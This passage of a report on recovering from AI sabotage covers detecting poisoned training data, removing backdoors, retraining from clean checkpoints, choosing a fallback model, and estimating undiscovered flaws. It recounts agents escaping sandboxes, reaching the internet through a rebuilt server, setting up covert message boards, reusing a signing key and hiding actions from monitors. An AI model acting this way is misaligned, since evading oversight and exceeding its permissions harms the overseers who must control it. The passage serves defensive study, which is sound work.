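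The results for harmless records also matter because, if the laboratory discards the suspect documents and has another model write replacements, those may make the successor worse too. Staff should first train a small model on the replacement data and compare its behaviour with that of a copy not trained on that data.

Having the fallback model rewrite the suspect documents would keep their useful content but may not remove the poison. Dixit reports that phantom transfer survived even when Draganov and colleagues paraphrased the whole dataset. None of the filters they tried reliably removed the bias, even when the filter was given the specific bias to look for.

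Detection works better when it looks at the dataset as a whole. Jürß and Liò turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They subtracted the numbers for clean answers to the same questions, averaged the differences, and looked for the topics closest to this average. When they used a clean version of the teacher for comparison, a topic related to the hidden bias was among the 20 closest in 97% of cases. When they used other models, the figure fell to 57%. On a scale that accounts for false alarms, where zero is guessing and one is perfect, the method scored 0.83 with the clean teacher and 0.46 with other models.

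A laboratory doing a clean-up has the advantage of knowing which model wrote the documents. It could generate the comparison answers with an early checkpoint of the suspect model, if that checkpoint was still clean, which may be hard to establish. But every document in the experiment came from a biased teacher, whereas 250 poisoned documents among 10 million would barely change the average. The method also identifies only a topic, often a broad one, and not whether the documents favour or oppose it.

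### Training the behaviour away

If a successor has already learned from suspect data, more training on clean data might remove what it learned. Souly and colleagues tried this with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. The backdoor slowly weakened over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the original training data, and a laboratory may not know this about its own data.

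Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known warning against relying on further training. Researchers deliberately planted backdoors in models, then applied the standard safety training of the time. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. During adversarial training, where researchers provoke bad behaviour and train against it, some models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they misbehaved less in tests but kept the backdoor.

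A later paper, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, describes an attempt to repeat the 2024 experiment with two Llama models. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the algorithm used to plant it, and on whether the planting included written reasoning. Some of these factors had the opposite effect from the one reported in 2024. The two studies therefore don't establish whether backdoors generally survive training.

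In further experiments, researchers planted 15 simple backdoors in a Llama model with eight billion parameters, then tried to remove them by training the model to answer ordinary questions like a pirate. Backdoors planted with LoRA were much easier to remove than those planted by training all the weights. Even under the conditions that made backdoors most durable, the pirate training reduced the bad behaviour by about a quarter before the model's mathematics score fell by a tenth. It is a poor remedy, but its partial success suggests that a more suitable one might work.

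Training all of a successor's weights makes it less likely to pick up behaviours accidentally from unrelated numbers, but could make a deliberate backdoor harder to remove. These findings come from different models and behaviours, so they may not hold for a developer's own models.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger and could measure whether the backdoor still worked. The laboratory does not know the trigger, but it could plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the successor, run the proposed training on it and see whether that backdoor disappears. If it survives, the training is clearly inadequate. Even if it disappears, the suspect model's backdoor may remain, because whether training removes a backdoor depends heavily on how it was planted.

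### Removing one learned behaviour

Staff can sometimes target a behaviour once they know what it is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that a single direction in the model's internal activity carried a preference for tigers. Nief and colleagues weakened or removed an animal preference by switching off the added LoRA weights at each occurrence of the model's name, "Qwen", in the system prompt.

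If a successor learned from the suspect model only through separate LoRA weights, and nobody has merged them into the original weights, engineers can delete the LoRA weights and keep the rest. This removes everything the successor learned from the suspect model by this route, even if nobody knows what that was. If the successor was trained in the usual way, by changing its original weights, staff would have to identify an unwanted behaviour before removing it, and they could not tell whether there was another.

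Suppressing a behaviour is easier than removing it. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to break into infrastructure during a hacking evaluation. Running a model with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products could reduce these attempts more than a hundredfold. This safeguard is valuable, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the attempts might return when a researcher runs the same model with a short, generic prompt. Staff should therefore test a successor under both conditions.

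### Retraining from a known-good copy

Going back to weights saved before the contamination removes everything the model learned afterwards, including backdoors that nobody has identified, without relying on a filter or on guessing a trigger. However, the developer loses the later training and has to replace the data.

Suppose the laboratory's successor model had been training for 40 days and was first trained on a suspect document on day 16. Engineers could return to the checkpoint from the end of day 15 and repeat the last 25 days of training with other data. They should not choose a later checkpoint just because it behaves normally. In the poisoning experiment, a backdoor appeared only after a model had trained on enough poisoned documents. A model that had trained on half that number might pass every test and still need fewer new poisoned examples to develop the backdoor than a clean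 model would.

The checkpoint from day 15 is clean only if the suspect model had not graded answers or changed the training code before then. If it had, the engineers would have to go back further, perhaps to the start. They should also read the 700 changes to the training code before restarting. This would take 50 engineers seven hours, much less time than they would lose by repeating 25 days of training with code that is still faulty.

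Retraining a contaminated successor is justified if it will write code, judge other models or produce more training data. Deletion may be enough for a small experimental model that nobody depends on. Staff should keep one sealed copy of any contaminated model as evidence, because investigators may later be able to use it to work out what the suspect model was trying to achieve.

### Whether the fallback model is clean

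Developers usually choose a fallback model by its age and ability, but a weaker model may be newer than the suspect model, and an old model may have been updated recently. The fallback model's training data, graders, training code and release date must all predate the contamination. Its starting weights must also come from a model that meets the same requirements.

Training data may have been contaminated before the suspect period used for infrastructure began. In this invented example, the laboratory started that period at the suspect model's first use of tools, 90 days before the withdrawal. But a model can write training examples without tools, so the suspect period for data starts when any checkpoint of the model first produced text that another model learned from. Here, that was 120 days before the withdrawal.

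| Candidate | Released before the withdrawal | What its records show | Suitable as a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 days | No changes since release | Yes, if its hash matches |
| B | 150 days | An update 30 days before the withdrawal used answers that the suspect model had graded | Only the original version |
| C | 95 days | Learned from examples that an early checkpoint of the suspect model wrote | No |
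| D | 60 days | A small model distilled from the suspect model | No |

Candidate C shows why checking the release date is not enough. It came out before the 90-day period began, but it had already been trained using the suspect model. Candidate D was trained with the suspect model as its teacher, so being cheap and weak does not make it a safe choice.

Even if the fallback model is older than the suspect model, both may have learned a bad habit from the same faulty tasks or from data that a still older model wrote. OpenAI found that, in rare cases, agents had learned to use improvised channels during the training of several of its models. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the July attack, though a different model led it. Staff should therefore test the fallback model for whatever the suspect model did, even if the fallback model's records are clean.

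If no recent model passes, the developer can use an older one and accept the loss of ability, or bring in an outside model. An outside model also needs checking, because its developer may have trained it on text that the suspect model published.

### The records that make tracing possible

These checks depend on lineage records, which connect each model to everything that shaped it. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it, because inspecting the text can miss what it passes on to models trained on it. OpenAI plans to filter synthetic data more strictly and to test the models it uses as teachers, including those it never releases.

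| Part of the lineage | What to record | What staff can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Each checkpoint's hash, the checkpoint it started from and the location of every copy | Which models are derivatives |
| Documents | The model and checkpoint that wrote, rewrote or selected each one, and when training used it | The last checkpoint from before the contamination |
| Scores | The grader, its version and instructions, and the score for each answer | What behaviour the suspect model rewarded |
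| Tasks and training code | Every version, with its author and approver | Which models trained with a faulty scorer |
| Use | Every place where a checkpoint is running, and who is responsible for it | Whether any copy is still active |

With these records, staff can list every model that the suspect model influenced directly, then every model that those models influenced, and continue until no new names appear. If the suspect model shaped three models and each of them supplied data to four others, staff have 15 models to examine. The effect may weaken at each step, but Gisler and colleagues note that researchers do not yet understand how much. Staff can test the more distant models later, but should not remove them from the list untested.

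The record of where models are running would probably have helped OpenAI find its last checkpoint sooner, because a model with little traffic is easy to overlook. A list of training data alone would not have revealed it.

The training system should write these records automatically, to storage that no model can change. If agents fill in the labels, a suspect model could label its own documents as human-written, and staff would keep them in the next training set. If a document has no reliable record, the laboratory should assume the suspect model wrote it.

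## Deciding when stronger models can be restored

In early July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt its compromised package server, put its agents back to work, and lost control of them again within about a day. The responders had done much of what a clean-up calls for. They had removed the shared password that research agents used on the server, blocked the flaw that had let agents make themselves administrators, and limited the kinds of request agents could send. The new server went into service on 6 July, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt server at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

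The repairs dealt with how agents had become administrators. But agents had also used the server to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, and neither required administrator rights. On the afternoon of 8 July, they set up a new message board using requests that required no login, so revoking their passwords made no difference. The rebuild had removed the old board only as a side effect, as OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders of the response hadn't understood the board's significance, so they had no reason to check whether agents could build another.

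Asking what the agents were trying to get from this server, and how else they could get it, might have exposed the gap. Another team could have supplied part of the answer, because it had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. The question would also have led to the test itself, ExploitGym, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. When the evaluations resumed, agents still faced tasks they couldn't solve and still rarely gave up, so they had the same reason to look for a way out.

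### The restart in October

In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Before resuming, it strengthened its environments and had teams of agents try to break out of them. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

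One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers corrected the source code in February, before anyone knew the error was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. A company could therefore have installed the latest release and still had the flaw.

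In a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable, OpenAI says the agents found no easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. This does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would catch, so it matters how reliable the monitors are. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

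OpenAI had agents attack the repaired system, which gave it a much better basis for restarting than it had in July. But such a test mainly shows whether agents can escape. A developer recovering from sabotage also has to estimate how much old damage its searchers missed.

### Comparing two searches

Two independent searches of the same material allow a rough estimate of how many flaws it contains. If the first search finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are found by both, the total is about *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

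Suppose the invented laboratory's fallback model finds 12 flaws in the access code. An outside model that has not seen those results finds 10, including 6 of the same 12. It has therefore found half of the fallback model's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are 20 in total. The two searches together found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, which leaves about four undiscovered.

With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. If the two lists had shared five flaws instead of six, the estimate would be 24 flaws, seven of them undiscovered. If they had shared seven, it would be about 17, two of them undiscovered.

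A bigger problem is that some flaws are harder to find than others. The formula assumes that the second searcher is as likely to find a flaw the first searcher found as one the first searcher missed. In practice, both searchers find mostly the easy flaws, so their lists overlap heavily and the searches look more thorough than they were. The next example has 40 flaws, half of them hard to find.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
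|---|---|---|---|
| Present in the code | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Chance that a searcher finds each one | 80% | 10% | |
| Found by each searcher, on average | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Found by both | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Found by at least one | 19.2 | 3.8 | 23 |

The formula gives 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25 flaws. Since the searchers have found 23, the laboratory would conclude that two remain, when 17 actually do. Flaws that neither searcher can find don't affect the estimate. Such flaws may be common, since every auditor in the experiment on sabotaged research missed 16 of the 33 planted flaws.

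The estimate is also too low if one searcher sees the other's results, because that increases the overlap. It is too high if the searchers divide up the work, such as when one concentrates on logins and the other on build scripts. Staff should therefore give both searchers the same files and not let either see the other's results until both have finished. Staff also have to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw, which is not always obvious.

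The most likely errors make the estimate of remaining flaws too low, so the estimate is more useful for delaying a restoration than for approving one. An estimate of 20 is a good reason to keep searching, but an estimate of two doesn't show that the code is nearly clean.

### Inserting test flaws

Harmless test flaws, inserted to measure searchers' detection rate, can also be used to estimate the total number of real flaws. If the searchers find 15 of 20 inserted flaws, their detection rate is 75%. If they also find 12 real flaws, the estimated total is 12 / 0.75 = 16, which leaves an estimated four undiscovered.

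Unlike the two-search method, this method works with a single searcher, and it gives some information even when the searcher finds no real flaws. But it takes many test flaws to show that a searcher is reliable. A searcher that found all 20 test flaws could still have a true detection rate as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. To show a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, the searcher would have to find 59 out of 59.

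These figures apply only to flaws like the inserted ones. Staff should insert several kinds, such as unapproved accounts, missing access checks and research records with a faulty scoring program, and report each kind separately. A searcher that found all ten unapproved accounts but only two of ten missing access checks would average 60%, which is far from its rate for either kind.

People may not be able to hide flaws as well as the suspect model could, so the laboratory could have that model write some of the test flaws while sealed off from the network. The model might deliberately write flaws that are easy to find, to make the searchers look better than they are, so its flaws should supplement those that people write.

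Someone outside the search team should write the list of inserted flaws and keep it where no searcher can read it. The flaws should go only into an isolated copy of the code, and staff should delete that copy after the test. Otherwise an engineer might accidentally merge a test flaw into the real code.

### Restoring one system at a time

A developer might safely let a strong model write web pages long before it could let the model manage login keys. Safety cases allow for this difference. Under the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which Anthropic uses, a safety case argues that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a given context. A safety case for writing web pages therefore doesn't support letting the same model manage keys.

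OpenAI has restored its models one workload at a time, limiting their network access, instructions and environments. Shutting down ExploitGym did not automatically clear less risky cyber evaluations to restart. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, work involving the Astra model was still paused in August, until staff could move it fully to the new security standard. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards.

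Starting with a small trial limits the damage if something goes wrong, but it can miss problems that appear only in longer work. In the July evaluations, agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned. A strong model that behaved well on 20-minute jobs would therefore need another trial before it worked unattended for a day.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such restoration. During limited internal use, a model for long tasks took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not covered, and the company withdrew it. Before restoring limited access, staff wrote tests based on those failures, added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. OpenAI says improving the model's results on the new tests made it behave more safely in real use. But tests based on known failures can't cover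 sabotage that nobody noticed, so a clean-up also needs evidence about the systems the model will return to.

The laboratory might set the following conditions for restoring a strong model whose own training records are clean. The suspect model should stay withdrawn, except for isolated study.

| Use, in order of return | Evidence required | Who approves | What stays restricted | What triggers another withdrawal |
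|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching isolated copies | Other agents have tried and failed to escape from the environment | Head of security | No network or working credentials | Any attempt to get out |
| Ordinary coding | Engineers have checked the 3,000 sensitive changes and the other changes the fallback model flagged | Heads of engineering and security | A person approves every merge; no changes to logins, builds or monitors | An attempt to weaken monitoring or hide a change |
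| Safety research | Staff have repeated the 25 results behind safeguards and safety claims | Head of safety | People write the plans; raw data goes to protected storage | Unexplained failures on safety tasks but not on similar work |
| Running infrastructure | Staff have rebuilt the affected machines and replaced all 5,000 credentials | Heads of engineering and security | No access to signing keys or backups | Any use of a replaced or false credential |
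| Writing training data or grading | Lineage records are complete, and successors have restarted from clean checkpoints | Head of safety and chief scientist | A second model grades a share of the same answers | Training starts to reward cheating |

Training comes last because its effects are the hardest to undo.

The triggers should include failed attempts. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argues that an incident begins as soon as a model shows intent to misbehave or tries to, even if a control stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This is a sensible rule for a newly restored model. If a barrier stops an agent from reading a password file, the attempt is still evidence about what the agent would do elsewhere.

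Staff should also practise withdrawing the model before they restore it. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* mentions a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Just before each restoration, staff should save a protected copy of the system. The copy will help them distinguish new changes from old ones if they have to withdraw the model again, although it might still contain damage from the first suspect period.

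### Who approves the return

In July, OpenAI did not have a clear enough rule about who could restart an evaluation. Its incident plan must now assign someone to approve restoration, among other decisions.

On 28 September, OpenAI published broader proposals in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because the way new abilities emerge in AI models makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

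The guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, setting thresholds that block further work, and using alerts that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

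According to thezvi, the September guidelines call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and for a record of dissenting views. thezvi would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto too, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

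Both arrangements leave the decision with people who are also responsible for the company's progress. They can still decide against releasing a model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its authority. But it is easier to cancel an upgrade while the previous model remains on sale than to leave staff without a strong model for another month.

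At the laboratory, the person who led the clean-up of a system should therefore be able to veto the model's return to it, and only the board should be able to overrule that veto. That person should not have approved the suspect model's work during the suspect period. The written case for restoration should list the remaining risks, including an estimate of how many flaws the searches missed. thezvi worries about relying on such lists, and one weakness is that people can list only the risks they have thought of.

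### The cost of waiting

Every week on a fallback model has drawbacks. OpenAI says its response to the July incident required substantial engineering work and significantly delayed its research. A fallback model makes more mistakes, and people have more changes to approve. After a month, tired engineers may approve changes without reading them properly, which would undermine the main safeguard of the emergency downgrade. A stronger model might also find damage that the fallback model keeps missing.

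A strong model may recognise and use leftovers that a weaker one might overlook, like the signing key that OpenAI's agents reused on 19 July. A strong model restored to a system with a forgotten foothold could therefore be the first model capable of using that foothold, even if it had no part in creating it.

The laboratory can compare the work lost by searching for another week with the damage that week is expected to prevent. Suppose a week's delay loses the equivalent of 2,000 working hours, and a strong model that found and used a forgotten foothold would cause 100,000 hours' worth of damage. If another week of searching cuts the chance of this from 10% to 7%, it saves 3,000 hours on average and is worth doing. If the following week would cut the chance only from 7% to 6%, it would save 1,000 hours on average, so the laboratory should stop searching and restore the model.

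These probabilities would be guesses, and the damage could be far greater if a foothold gave access to the model weights or a successor's training data. The calculation is therefore most useful for ordinary systems that staff can repair. For systems where damage would be permanent, the developer should wait for the evidence it decided in advance to require, even if the delay seems expensive.

People also disagree about how much a developer can learn without putting a model to use. OpenAI says its experience with the long-task model reinforced the value of releasing models in stages and learning from the results. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, argues that fixing problems only as they emerge effectively guarantees failures. He wants the industry to learn instead from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering, which build in more redundancy.

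Robinson's argument is stronger for a developer that has just caught its model in sabotage, because the use involved in a trial could trigger some of the remaining damage. OpenAI is right that some failures appear only in use, but the developer can run its first trials on isolated copies of its systems, with no real credentials or customers. The strong model could search those copies for damage, which would let it help with the clean-up before anyone trusted it with live systems.

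### Independent review

METR has proposed that AI companies systematically record incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A company could hardly investigate every such case in full, so it has to choose which ones to examine in depth.

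METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, what safeguards were active and whether the agents tried to deceive people. It also wants them to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the cause. The remedies matter most when deciding whether to restore a stronger model. In July, OpenAI's remedies addressed one flaw in the server but left the impossible tasks in place.

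To answer these questions, outside researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers train a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This work could take weeks or months, while OpenAI's autumn pause lasted 11 days. A developer could have outsiders do a narrower check before it restores the model for limited uses, then wait for the full investigation before letting the model run infrastructure or write training data.

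Outside reviewers currently depend on the company's cooperation. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but says the terms fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This partly protects readers, who will at least know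 that something is missing.

Money can also limit evaluators' independence. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Even without such ties, a company that offers access voluntarily can largely decide which risks outsiders examine and what the public learns.

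These reviews also leave out much of what a clean-up needs. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to work against the company, whether tests can provoke this, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether monitors would notice the reasoning behind it. If Apollo found that a model had tried it, OpenAI would know where to start searching for damage, but none of the four questions covers whether earlier damage is gone.

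The laboratory should therefore ask its outside reviewers to run the second search and keep the list of inserted test flaws. The reviewers should also try the original attack methods on the repaired systems, because a developer's claim to have fixed a flaw is not independent evidence. The agreement should let them publish which systems they could not examine, and the laboratory should keep strong models out of those systems until someone independent has checked them.
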